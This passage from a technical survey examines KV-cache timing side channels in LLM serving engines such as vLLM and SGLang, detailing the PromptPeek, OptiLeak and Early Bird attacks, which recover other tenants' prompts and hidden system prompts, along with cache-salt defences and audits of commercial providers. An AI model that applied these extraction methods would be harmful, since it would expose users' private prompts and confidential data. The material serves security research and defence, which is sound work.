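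The ranking also depends on what the attacker can measure. In the follow-up *On the Incomparability of Cache Algorithms in Terms of Timing Leakage*, Cañones, Köpf and Reineke (2018) studied an attacker who sees only a program's total running time. They proved that, against this attacker, no deterministic rule is better than another for all programs. In a cache with two lines, for example, LRU makes one set of five read sequences distinguishable and FIFO does not, while the reverse is true for another set of four. Neither analysis covers random eviction. In the model of *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), Prime+Probe needed about 4,000 rounds for a 90% chance of success under LRU, and nearly 24,000 under a partly random rule.

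### What carries over to a KV cache

As in a processor cache, a hit in vLLM changes which blocks are next in line for eviction. The hit itself evicts nothing, but its blocks go to the back of the queue when the request ends. Both versions of the processor channel have counterparts in vLLM. Where tenants can reuse each other's entries, an observer can probe for the victim's own text, as with shared memory. If a cache salt prevents this, the tenants' entries still share one eviction queue, much as unrelated programs share a cache set. vLLM's queue also keeps idle blocks in exact order, so the observer avoids the errors that pseudo-LRU causes.

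However, a single hit is much harder to see in one large pool than in a small set. In an eight-way set, one read by the victim can move the receiver's line an eighth of the way to eviction. The travel assistant's pool had 40,000 blocks, with 100 new ones written each second. If a victim reuses a 2,000-token prompt that nobody has touched since the observer wrote a marker, the prompt's 125 blocks move behind the marker in the eviction order, and the marker is evicted after 398.75 seconds instead of 400. Ordinary changes in load would easily hide this difference. A new prompt of the same length would also move the marker 125 places, so the observer can't tell from the marker whether the victim's request hit or missed.

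A processor attacker can also learn roughly where the victim's data lies, because each set serves only certain addresses. A KV cache with a single queue doesn't reveal this, because all tenants' requests move the same marker toward eviction, whatever they contain. An observer who can reuse only their own entries learns how much cache space the other tenants have used, but not what they stored there.

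Reading LRU state is also much faster in a processor cache than in an LLM inference cache. Xiong and Szefer's receiver needed about 560 cycles, or 150 nanoseconds, per round. In the travel-assistant example, B had to wait more than 400 seconds between probes for the same text, or pay to fill the pool.

Both the timing gap and the scheduling noise are larger for an LLM answer than for a processor cache access. Addagada measured a gap of 117 milliseconds for a 2,119-token prefix, tens of millions of times the gap between an L1 hit and a miss. A gap that large should be easier to detect from one answer, but on Sun and Xiao's busy cluster, the noise was enough to prevent a simple time threshold from detecting a cached text of about that length.

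In a processor, the receiver can read any line on its own, but cached prompt blocks form prefix chains. To check a block late in a prompt, an observer has to send everything before it, which renews every block that hits. But one probe can reveal more than one bit. Because vLLM evicts a prompt from its end, the delay for a partly evicted marker indicates roughly how many of its blocks are left. At 100 blocks a second, though, a marker of 125 blocks is evicted completely in little more than a second. To have a good chance of probing a marker while it is partly evicted, an observer would need a much longer one, or several written at different times.

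## PromptPeek: inferring a victim's eviction from the attacker's own entries

In the travel-assistant example, B could test only texts that B could write out in full. PromptPeek, Wu and colleagues' attack on SGLang, recovers a prompt the attacker doesn't know, one token at a time. This takes long enough that the server may evict the victim's prompt before the attacker has finished. The attacker can't look up the prompt to check whether it is still cached, so they check one of their own later entries instead. If that entry is gone, the victim's prompt has probably been evicted too, because LRU removes the least recently used entries first.

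### Recovering one token at a time

Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert", where each word counts as one token, and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker gives this fragment to their own language model and takes its most likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the". They then send the fragment to the server once with each word added to the end. The request that ends in "an" matches four cached tokens, and the others match three.

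At the rate Addagada measured, one more cached token saves about 0.05 milliseconds, far too little to notice in a single answer. But the server in this attack used longest-prefix-match scheduling, which runs the waiting requests with the most cached prefix tokens first. This raises the hit rate because the server reuses cached text before evicting it. A match of one extra token also moves a request ahead of others in the queue, so the attacker can watch the order of the answers instead of timing them.

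The order of the answers may also change by chance. The attacker therefore sends identical dummy requests before and after the guesses, each ending in the same very unlikely word. The first dummies keep the server busy, so the guesses wait and the scheduler sorts them. Once the server has processed a dummy, the remaining dummies also match four tokens. A correct guess keeps its place between the two groups of dummies, while wrong guesses fall behind both. If every guess comes back after the last dummy, none was right, and the attacker tries the next candidates from their model.

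### A wrong guess as a marker

When many guesses in a row fail, the next word may be unusual, or the server may have evicted the rest of the victim's prompt, in which case no guess can succeed. The attacker can't tell which by resending the recovered fragment, because their own requests keep that part in the cache. They also can't request the rest of the prompt, because they don't know it yet.

The attacker can use earlier wrong guesses to check whether the victim's prompt has been evicted. While looking for "are", for example, the attacker may have sent "Imagine you were". The server stored "were" after the victim's prompt, and probably nobody else has used it since. Under LRU, if the server has evicted "were", it has also evicted everything last used before it, including the rest of the victim's prompt. The attacker resends the wrong guess between dummies with an equally long match. If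 "were" is still cached, the request keeps its place. If it has been evicted, the request matches one token fewer and falls behind the dummies, and the attacker moves on to another prompt.

A wrong guess thus becomes a marker without extra work. It works only once, because resending it renews the entry or stores it again. The attacker therefore needs a different wrong guess for each check, but guessing a difficult token produces hundreds of them.

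The inference can fail if the victim reuses the prompt after the attacker sent the wrong guess, because the prompt may then stay in the cache longer than the marker. Wu and colleagues call this a corner case and leave it out of their analysis, but it is common in conversations. The mistake makes the attacker abandon a prompt that they could have continued to read, though it doesn't add wrong words to the recovered text. This happens most with the prompts that victims use most often.

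### Starting from a cleared cache

An attacker who picks a prompt at random doesn't know how long it has been in the cache or how soon it will be evicted. PromptPeek therefore begins by filling the GPU's memory with long, unrelated requests, which forces out the older prompts. The attacker checks whether one of these filler requests has been evicted, just as they do with a wrong guess. They then wait briefly for new prompts to arrive and start on one of those. If $N$ users each send $f$ requests per second, about $Nft$ prompts arrive in $t$ seconds. For example, 200 users who each send 0.004 requests per second would send about eight prompts in ten seconds.

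The attacker can't choose whose prompt this will be, but may recognise a colleague by a template they always use, or a customer by their name if the application puts it near the start of the prompt.

### How much the attack recovered

Wu and colleagues ran SGLang with the model Llama2-13B on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The server processed up to 16 requests at a time, and the attacker had its own copy of the same model. Simulated users sent prompts from four datasets. The researchers used UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, to measure how much text the attacker could recover under different loads. To measure how much effort the attack took, they used the other three datasets: 180 fill-in-the-blank templates from the marketplace PromptBase, 153 prompts that assign the model a role, and 1,000 instructions.

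The table gives averages over these three datasets, except in the last column, which gives the range.

| What the attacker wants | Prompts recovered in full or in part | Share of the text recovered | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input, with the template known | 99% | 99% | 50 to 132 |
| The template, with the input and the answer known | 98% | 91% | 18 to 59 |
| The whole prompt, with no prior knowledge | 95% | 81% | 126 to 212 |

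The first column of percentages counts partial recoveries as successes. Without prior knowledge, the attacker completely recovered 899 of the 1,000 instructions but only 56 of the 180 PromptBase prompts, which contain emojis, typing errors and irregular layouts.

A few difficult tokens account for most of the guesses. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses each, but the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. Private details can be easy to guess. In a template for calculating body mass index, 60 guesses were enough to find the user's gender, age, weight and height.

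These figures come from favourable conditions. Only one user was sending prompts, so little other traffic was filling the cache, and the results are weak evidence of how well the attacker detects evictions on a busy server. The counts also leave out the dummies, and each batch of guesses needs more than 16 before it and more than 16 after it. This nearly doubles the number of requests if the attacker sends 40 guesses at a time. The experiments were also local, whereas in a cloud service with many GPUs, the attacker's requests would have to reach the GPU that holds the victim's prompt, or a cache that several GPUs share.

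### Memory, traffic and the length recovered

Wu and colleagues measured how the average length of text recovered from the UltraChat prompts changed with the number of users. The length stayed about the same up to 200 users, with nearly the whole prompt recovered each time, and fell sharply beyond that. They then kept 200 users and reduced the usable GPU memory. The recovered length began to fall when the usable memory dropped below 70 gigabytes.

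A simple estimate explains both results. If the victim's prompt stays cached for $T$ seconds and the attacker needs $\tau$ seconds per token on average, they can recover about

$$L = \frac{T}{\tau}$$

tokens, or the whole prompt if it is shorter than that. More users fill the memory faster and reduce $T$. At two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up about 26 gigabytes, so going from 80 gigabytes to 40 cuts the room for the cache from about 54 to 14, or by almost three quarters.

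At one megabyte per token, 54 gigabytes hold about 54,000 tokens. Assuming each request leaves 300 tokens behind, 200 users fill that space in a little over four minutes and 1,000 users in less than one. The attacker's guesses mainly take time. They add little to the cache because each shares all but its last token or two with the recovered text. Recovery was best with about 40 guesses per batch, because smaller batches took more rounds and larger ones added unnecessary guesses.

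Two hundred of these users together send only about 0.74 requests per second. For comparison, Sun and Xiao put half the capacity of a smaller GPU, running an 8-billion-parameter model, at 2.27 to 2.93 requests per second. At three quarters of capacity, their server evicted the victim's text before the probe in 26% to 32% of trials when the cache was 94% full, and in 2% to 11% when it was about half full. A busy server with little memory therefore gives some protection, but it also gets fewer cache hits.

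Newer models weaken this protection because they store less per token. Wu and colleagues repeated the role-prompt test with Llama3-8B, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values, and the attacker fully recovered all 153 prompts in all three scenarios. Without prior knowledge, this took 306 guesses per token, compared with 126 for Llama2-13B, where 33 prompts remained incomplete. Because the entries were smaller, the attacker apparently had time to work through difficult tokens that they would otherwise have had to abandon. Moving old entries to main memory or disk instead of deleting them should have a similar effect.

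### Incremental eviction

If a full server clears all idle entries at once, as Wu and colleagues assume, the inference hardly depends on LRU, because the server evicts the victim's idle prompt along with the wrong guess. Current servers evict step by step. *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management* describes SGLang's code as stopping eviction once it has freed enough tokens. The order of last use then matters, and the two possible results of a check are no longer equally informative.

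| The wrong guess is | If the server clears everything at once | If the server evicts step by step |
|---|---|---|
| still cached | the victim's prompt is still cached | the victim's prompt may be gone |
| gone | the victim's prompt is gone, unless someone has used it since | the victim's prompt is gone, unless someone has used it since |

With the earlier eviction age of 400 seconds, a prompt the victim last used at 12:00 leaves the cache at 12:06:40, and a wrong guess the attacker sent at 12:01 leaves at 12:07:40. For the minute in between, the attacker keeps guessing at a prompt that is no longer cached. An older marker shortens this delay, so the best marker is the first wrong guess sent after the prompt's last use.

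In SGLang's tree, the attacker's own correct guesses can count as uses of the victim's prompt. When a request matches the beginning of a stored segment, the code in the walk-through updates the whole segment's time of last use before splitting off the part that didn't match. A correct guess of "an" therefore also renews "IT expert", which the attacker hasn't found yet. Suppose this happens at 12:03. The rest of the prompt now lasts until 12:09:40, but the wrong guess from 12:01 still disappears at 12:07:40, so an attacker who relies on it as a marker gives up two minutes too early. Only wrong guesses sent after the latest correct one are reliable markers.

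The same behaviour keeps the victim's prompt in the cache. As long as the attacker guesses each token within the eviction age of 400 seconds, the rest of the prompt never becomes old enough to evict, and the limit of $T/\tau$ no longer applies. In vLLM, a request renews only the blocks it matches, so this problem doesn't arise.

Clearing the cache at the start still works with step-by-step eviction. The filler requests push out the older prompts one after another, and by the time the server evicts the first filler entry, it has already evicted every idle entry older than that. The memory remains full of filler, but the server evicts the filler before new prompts because the filler is older.

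### Servers that run requests in arrival order

The ordering signal depends on a scheduler that most servers no longer use by default. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao examined nine widely used engines and found that all of them admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default. SGLang offers longest-prefix-match scheduling as an option, while vLLM offers only arrival order or per-request priorities. Wu and colleagues left arrival order out of their study because they considered it unsuited to cache sharing, but vLLM reuses prefixes under it.

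When the server processes requests in arrival order, a correct guess no longer overtakes the others, so the attacker has to detect the match from its timing. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes an attack that detects single-token matches this way, repeating each measurement and forcing evictions in between.

The eviction inference doesn't depend on the scheduler, because it uses only the order in which the server evicts entries. A wrong guess would be a poor marker here, since losing one token barely changes the delay. But the attacker can write a marker of a few thousand tokens, whose loss is easy to time on an idle server. For busy servers, Sun and Xiao developed a more sensitive test, in which the attacker queues short requests behind the probe. If the probe hits, all of these requests finish earlier. With other traffic at up to half of the server's capacity, one probe detected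 a cached text of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. They used the test on texts from another account, but the time saved by a hit doesn't depend on who wrote the entry, so it should work for markers as well.

The unit of reuse affects the recovery of unknown text more than the detection of evictions. SGLang matches single tokens by default, so the attacker can confirm one token at a time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scheduler should favour a request only if its match is longer by several tokens, so that the attacker has to guess them all together. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* proposes something similar for both the scheduler and the cache. vLLM already requires a block of 16 correct tokens for each new match. Under any of these schemes, an attacker can still write a marker that fills whole blocks and check later whether it has been evicted.

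### OptiLeak: fewer guesses for the same signal

PromptPeek generated its guesses with an ordinary language model. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same ordering signal on SGLang but trained the guessing model for the victim's field. Its attacker knows, for instance, that users of a hospital's server ask medical questions, and can obtain similar questions from public sources.

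The training has two stages. The model first learns to continue texts from the field. The attacker then looks for tokens that the model still ranks low, often specialist terms, pairs each with the wrong token that the model ranked higher, and trains the model toward the correct one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters.

| Questions | Requests per token, ordinary model | Requests per token, trained model | Prompts recovered within 500 requests |
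|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 42.0 | 21.6 | 18% before training, 29% after |
| FinanceBench (company finances) | 240.8 | 19.3 | 2% before, 88% after |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.5 | 208.7 | 0% before, 11% after |

On FinanceBench, the number of requests per token fell by a factor of 12.5. Almost all of this reduction came from the first stage, which alone brought the number down to 20.8. Larger guessing models did no better, so the attack doesn't need much hardware. The guessing model's training does need to match the field of the questions, though. A model trained on finance questions needed 967 requests per token for the medical research questions, about 50% more than the untrained model.

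Fewer guesses also make eviction less of an obstacle, because $\tau$ is smaller and the attacker recovers more of the prompt before it is evicted. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this effect. Their attacker stops after a fixed number of requests and doesn't check markers. They expect the trained model to be useful under arrival-order scheduling too, where the attacker would use TTFT instead of the order of answers, but they didn't test this. They also describe vLLM as matching single tokens, although it matches whole blocks, so the savings they measured on SGLang may not apply to vLLM.

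They propose that providers could use the same model for defence. The provider would simulate the attack on each new cache entry, estimate how many requests it takes to recover the text, and evict the entry before a real attacker could send that many. This rule would evict the most predictable prompts first, and these would often be common templates, which many users share and which save the most work when cached.

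## Early Bird: clearing a shared cache by forcing evictions

PromptPeek's attacker relies on the order in which answers arrive, which works only with a scheduler that few servers use by default. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, first posted in 2024, with a journal version in 2025) describes an attack that recovers a prompt from TTFT alone. One measurement of a token's delay is too noisy to trust, so the attacker repeats it. Before each repetition, the attacker clears the previous guess from the cache by sending unrelated requests until the server has evicted everything else.

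### The time one token saves

Song and colleagues estimate the signal for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the GPU performs at most 312 trillion operations per second:

$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12}} \text{ s} \approx 0.045 \text{ ms}.$$

After a hit, the GPU only has to load the token's keys and values from its memory. These are two sets of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number, and the memory delivers 1.5 trillion bytes per second:

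$$\frac{2 \times 4096 \times 32 \times 2}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \text{ s} \approx 0.35 \text{ microseconds}.$$

Loading is almost 130 times faster than computing, but it shortens a TTFT of tens of milliseconds by only 0.045 milliseconds per token, and the attacker has to detect that difference. The estimate is close to the 0.05 milliseconds per token that Addagada measured. For a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, Song and colleagues estimate the computing time at 0.45 milliseconds, so the timing difference per token is greater for larger models.

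In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran the attack again on SGLang without any defence and found the same dependence on model size. The attacker had a list of 467 possible next tokens, could try them all, and found the right one in 92.4% of cases with a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The server handled one request at a time, so the timing had unusually little noise.

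### Why the attacker has to clear the cache

The target is an application's hidden system prompt. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the model in two ways: through the application, which puts the system prompt in front of the user's text, and directly, with a prompt that the attacker writes in full. One reading then takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends unrelated requests until the server has evicted both the system prompt and the attacker's earlier guesses.
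2. They send any question through the application, which puts the system prompt back in the cache.
3. They wait 0.2 seconds, so that the entry is in place.
4. They send the text recovered so far plus one guessed token directly to the model, ask for a single token of output, and measure the TTFT.

The first probe of a guess would work without step 1. But that probe also stores the guess in the cache, so a second probe of the same guess would hit whether or not the guess was right. Different guesses don't interfere with each other in this way, because each ends in a different token.

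PromptPeek also fills the memory with unrelated requests, but only once, before it picks a victim. Early Bird's attacker can do this before every reading because step 2 restores the secret. If the secret were a private message that another user sent once, the first flush would evict it, and the attacker would have to wait for that user to send it again.

### Detection and recovery

In the first version of the work, Song and colleagues cleared the cache with an SGLang administrator command, which an outside attacker probably couldn't use. The journal version used ordinary requests instead. It also compared each guess with a prompt that was certain to miss the cache, which should cancel out slow changes in the server's speed. The two versions also used different models and test prompts, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

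| | 2024 version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Hits recognised from one reading | 55% | 88% |
| Misses mistaken for hits in one reading | 42% | 10% |
| Readings per guess | 100 | 10 |
| Hits recognised from all readings | 86% | 99% |
| Misses mistaken for hits in all readings | 5% | 0.3% |
| Requests per recovered token | 234 | 111 |

False alarms matter a lot because the attacker builds every later guess on the tokens already accepted. A language model trained on public system prompts supplied the guesses, and it took 5.57 tries on average to reach the right token, which means about 4.6 wrong guesses per token. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the attacker would accept a wrong guess for about 38% of tokens. With a rate of 0.3%, this falls to 1.4%.

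In the complete attack, Song and colleagues recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 4%. At that accuracy, only about three attempts in ten would recover ten tokens in a row. The attacker also gave up on a token after 80 guesses. Out of 200 system prompts, the attacker recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from each of the best 100 and 17.9 from each of the best 50. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, about a paragraph of a travel planner's instructions. Song and colleagues attribute these limits mainly to the guessing model, which they trained for only a few hours on one GPU.

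Yan and Zhang's results suggest that ten readings won't always be enough. They trained a classifier to separate hits from misses and measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hit as more likely to be a hit than a randomly chosen miss (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.807 with ten readings and 0.962 with twenty. Each extra reading of the same guess needs another flush.

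### The cost of a flush

With SGLang's default settings at the time, 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each cleared the cache in about five seconds. This worked in all 10,000 tests.

Under LRU, once the attacker has written as much new text as the pool holds, the server has evicted every idle entry that was there before, unless someone used it in the meantime. The attacker doesn't need to know what those entries were, how popular they were or who wrote them. One pass over the pool is enough because the server evicts all the older entries before any of the filler, whereas under random eviction some old entries would survive. Other tenants' new text helps the attacker, as do running requests, which leave less room for idle entries.

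Fifteen requests of 200 tokens total only 3,000 tokens, which is very little for a GPU's cache. Song and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that SGLang dropped all cached tokens when a large batch of requests arrived, which may be why so few tokens were enough to clear it. If a server evicts step by step, the attacker has to fill the whole pool.

The travel assistant's pool of 40,000 blocks, or 640,000 tokens, is realistic today. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Addagada's tests, has 28 layers with four sets of keys and values in each, and each set takes 512 bytes per token. The total is about 57 kilobytes per token, so the pool would occupy 37 of an A100's 80 gigabytes. The 3,000 tokens from the original attack would fill less than half a percent of the pool.

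Addagada's A100 processed uncached prompts at about 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a flush takes

$$\frac{640{,}000}{14{,}000} \approx 45 \text{ seconds}$$

if the GPU does nothing else. The next table compares this with the original five seconds, assuming ten readings per guess and one flush per reading.

| | 5-second flush | 45-second flush |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 50 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
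| An average token (5.57 guesses) | 4.6 minutes | 42 minutes |
| The longest prompt recovered (513 guesses) | 7 hours | 2.7 days |

The attacker can save time by trying many guesses after each flush. Ten flushes would then be enough to recover a token, which would take about 7.5 minutes with the larger pool.

The filler also accounts for most of the attack's cost. The 111 requests per token evidently exclude it, since 5.57 guesses, with ten readings per guess and one deliberate miss to compare with each reading, already come to 111. In March 2025, Song and colleagues priced these requests at $0.001 to $0.16 per recovered token, depending on the model. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million input tokens, a flush of 640,000 tokens costs $0.32, so the 56 flushes for an average token cost about $18.

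These requirements grow in proportion to the size of the pool. If the server moves evicted blocks to main memory, the attacker has to fill that too. A flood that occupies a GPU for 45 seconds would also slow other users' responses, and a provider's rate limits may not allow it. In practice, a larger cache makes this attack harder, whereas it gave PromptPeek's attacker more time.

Keeping popular prompts longer doesn't necessarily help. SGLang recommends its `lfu` policy, which evicts the prefixes with the fewest hits, to operators who want popular prompts to survive bursts of one-off traffic. Under `lfu`, a flood would leave a popular system prompt in place but still remove a wrong guess that has had few hits. The attacker wants this result, and it makes step 2 unnecessary.

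### Larger blocks

Early Bird depends on testing one token at a time. Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares text only in units of several tokens, which the attacker has to guess together. The attacker again gave up after 80 guesses, and the last column includes the requests used on text the attacker never recovered.

| Tokens in a unit | Recovery rate | Requests per token |
|---|---|---|
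| 1 | 91.5% | 215 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 287 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 337 |
| 4 | 49.0% | 471 |

With blocks of four tokens, the attacker still recovers about half of the text, because much of a system prompt is predictable. vLLM's default is 16 tokens per block. Addagada reports that older versions of vLLM could run with single-token blocks, but version 0.26.0 will not start with that setting. The figure of $10^{83}$ possible blocks treats all combinations of tokens as equally likely, which overstates the difficulty of guessing ordinary prose. But the recovery rate fell by 27% between three tokens and four, and even if each further token reduced the rate by only another 27%, the attacker would recover about 1% of 16-token blocks. Guessing free text is therefore infeasible in practice on current vLLM, except where the wording is highly formulaic.

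Block size doesn't protect a single unknown field, such as an account number, in a known template, because checking each candidate still takes only one request. Addagada estimates that an eight-digit number has only $10^4$ to $10^6$ possibilities left if the attacker knows the bank branch. An attacker with a list of customers can skip this search and check only the entries on the list to learn which customers the application has recently dealt with.

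Addagada's count of one request assumes that the attacker can tell a hit from a miss in one reading. That is doubtful if the prompt ends soon after the field, because a hit on one block saves less than a millisecond. If another 800 tokens of known text follow, the server can reuse their 50 blocks only if the number is correct, because they belong to the same prefix chain. The difference is then about 40 milliseconds, which an attacker could detect in one reading on a quiet server. A field near the start of a long template is therefore the easiest to check.

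Song and colleagues tested this kind of confirmation on a commercial service. They built an application that summarises documents with DeepSeek's model and sends every user's text through one account, so that all its users share a cache. The attacker tried to find out which of 200 documents, each about 12,000, 18,000 or 24,000 tokens long, the victim had submitted. Counting any response in under two seconds as a hit was 89% accurate, with false alarms for 5% of documents. For ethical reasons, Song and colleagues didn't try to force evictions on the live service. An attacker who doesn't clear the cache can test each document reliably only once, and must then wait for its entry to expire. They say this takes around five minutes of inactivity on services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

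### Readings on a busy server

Other tenants' requests make each reading less reliable, which raises the number of flushes. Abu Bakar (2026) measured this effect in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, using a vLLM server that was running an 8-billion-parameter model for real users. Abu Bakar compared the response times of cached and uncached prompts while added programs kept sending requests.

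The first measure was the difference between the two average times, divided by the typical spread of the times. It fell from 0.78 without added load to 0.21 with two programs running, so most of the signal was lost at the first sustained load. It fell further, to 0.14 with four programs and 0.08 with eight, but these drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

In a second experiment of 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of each probe's duration overlapped with the added requests. The table shows three of the eight overlap levels. A reading counts as correct if the cached prompt was faster than the uncached one.

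| Overlap with added requests | AUROC | One reading correct | Majority of nine correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming independent errors. On the same assumption, an attacker at 61% overlap would need more than 600 readings to be as sure as an attacker with nine readings and no added load. If each reading required a 45-second flush, checking one guess would take almost eight hours.

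The signal was weakest at medium load. Abu Bakar suggests that when requests come and go, one prompt of a pair may meet a busy server and the other an idle one, while a saturated server is slow for both. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted unreliable readings better than the amount of overlap did. When Abu Bakar alternated between no added load, 40% overlap and full overlap, the signal was also weaker at 40% than at full overlap, so changes over the day are less likely to have caused the pattern.

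The main drop appeared again on a vLLM server with two GPUs, where the first measure fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because other work was running on the same hardware, which left no quiet period for comparison.

Abu Bakar nevertheless rejects load as a defence. The operator doesn't control it, and it may disappear at night, when an attacker is free to probe. The attacker can also repeat readings or adjust their threshold to the load they observe. A majority vote is also crude, since it ignores how large each difference was. Sun and Xiao's test with queued requests, for example, stayed reliable at up to half of the server's capacity. Creating extra load would use computing power and slow down legitimate users. Abu Bakar recommends isolating tenants' entries, or at least sharing them in a way that never lets an untrusted tenant see a hit on someone else's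 text.

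## What evictions reveal when tenants cannot reuse each other's entries

The usual way to isolate tenants' entries, as Abu Bakar recommends, is to give each tenant its own cache salt. A tenant's probes then never hit another tenant's entries, which stops both PromptPeek and Early Bird. But all the entries still share one pool and one eviction queue, so each tenant's entries are evicted sooner when the others write more.

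### How a salt separates tenants

Each of vLLM's block keys depends on the one before it, so a salt $s$ has to enter only the first:

$$h_0 = H(s, T_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, T_j).$$

If two tenants with different salts send the same text, their first keys differ, and so do all later keys, because the keys are chained. A lookup with the wrong salt therefore fails at the first block. It is practically impossible for two different inputs to produce the same key with SHA-256, the default hash function. vLLM's design document warns operators of shared servers that a faster, non-cryptographic option makes these collisions more likely.

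The salt is an optional request field called `cache_salt`. The GitHub user dr75, in *[RFC]: Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, proposed it in April 2025. Requests without a salt still share one cache. An operator can use one salt per organisation or per user. The model never receives the salt, so the salt doesn't affect the answer.

Anyone who knows a salt can reuse the entries cached under it, so salts must be hard to guess. In KVGov, Addagada's proposed system, the server computes the salt from the tenant's identity using a keyed hash function (HMAC) and a key that only the server holds. Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. It cut the success rate of three published attacks from 100% to zero, but Addagada notes that both figures follow from the simulation's design. KVGov also audits tenants and keeps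 prompts with personal data out of the cache, but the salt accounted for the whole reduction.

Salts reduce performance mainly by preventing tenants from reusing each other's cache entries. vLLM's document describes salts as protection "without compromising performance", which is true only if the only work counted is what the salt itself adds. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao measured how much work two vLLM instances completed under different sharing rules. Their first workload was mostly continuing conversations, and the second had more questions about documents that several accounts used.

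| Who can reuse an entry | Throughput, mostly conversations | Throughput, more shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% |
| The same account | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| Nobody | 38.1% | 43.4% |

A salt for each account costs little when most reuse happens within accounts anyway. A different salt for every request would forfeit all reuse.

Placing the salt later in the chain would preserve more sharing. dr75 suggested letting each message have its own salt, so that everyone shares the system prompt, an organisation shares a document, and only one user can reuse the question. Addagada proposes adding the salt at the first block where tenants' prompts diverge. For a shared opening of 2,000 tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing. If only the first 1,500 of those 2,119 tokens are shared, the estimate falls to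 63%. Neither figure comes from a running system, because vLLM's option always adds the salt at the first block.

Addagada argues that salting the common opening would add no protection, since every tenant hits those blocks. That holds only if the opening is always in the cache. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao point out that an observer can still tell whether someone has used a shared template, such as the travel assistant's instructions.

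### Audits of live services

In 2024, several commercial services still each shared one cache among all their users. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers that September and October. To create a possible hit, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, several times if necessary, then sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750 letters from a second account. To create a miss, they sent fresh random letters. They measured the response time 250 times for each case, and counted a provider as caching only if there was less than a one in 100 million chance of seeing so large a difference without a cache.

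The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared entries between unrelated users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's model shared entries only within an organisation. The nine negative results are weaker evidence, because a cache can exist without producing a detectable timing difference. DeepSeek, for example, announced prompt caching in 2024, but the audit detected none there.

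Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending reuse between organisations. Sun and Xiao report in *Isonomy* that providers restricted sharing to single accounts after Gu and colleagues' audit.

This restriction protects tenants only if each has a separate account. Sun and Xiao tested it on their own cluster with a cached text of 7,168 tokens. When the probe came from another account, its advantage was too small to distinguish from noise, with an upper bound of 0.071. When it came from the victim's account, the upper bound was 0.263, close to the 0.285 they measured with no isolation.

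Gateways can put strangers into one account. OpenRouter, for example, gives its users access to many providers through a single login. By default it contacts each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the effect on three providers in November and December 2025, using prompts of 4,096 random letters of which the first 3,891 matched. When two accounts contacted the providers directly, Fahey found no sharing between them. Through OpenRouter, one user's prompts produced cache hits for another at all three:

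- At Groq, every response that reported a number of cached tokens showed a hit.
- At Fireworks, the difference in timing was far too large to be chance.
- At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests hit.

The sharing disappeared when users gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025 and doesn't report a fix.

Timing alone would not have met Fahey's threshold at Groq, but the service reported how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, as some providers do in their usage data. An attacker who can read that number doesn't need to measure response times.

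Sun and Xiao have also observed production relays that merge their clients' identities. They recommend that whoever can tell tenants apart should supply the salt, which at OpenRouter would be the gateway. OpenAI already accepts a cache key with each request, but Fahey notes that the key only influences which server handles the request, so users with different keys may still share a server. Sun and Xiao also mention a shared cache layer that left the salt out of its keys, which made hits between tenants visible again.

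### Measuring other tenants' writing with markers

Because tenants with separate salts still share the eviction queue, an observer can measure how fast it moves by watching their own entries.

Suppose the travel assistant's server still has 40,000 blocks and its tenants write 100 new ones a second, but each tenant now has its own salt. The observer writes a marker of random text every 10 seconds and keeps a list of them. After ten minutes the list has 60 markers, and LRU evicts them in the order in which the observer wrote them. The observer can find the dividing line with six reads:

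| Age of the marker | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 seconds | hit |
| 450 seconds | miss |
| 370 seconds | hit |
| 410 seconds | miss |
| 390 seconds | hit |
| 400 seconds | miss |

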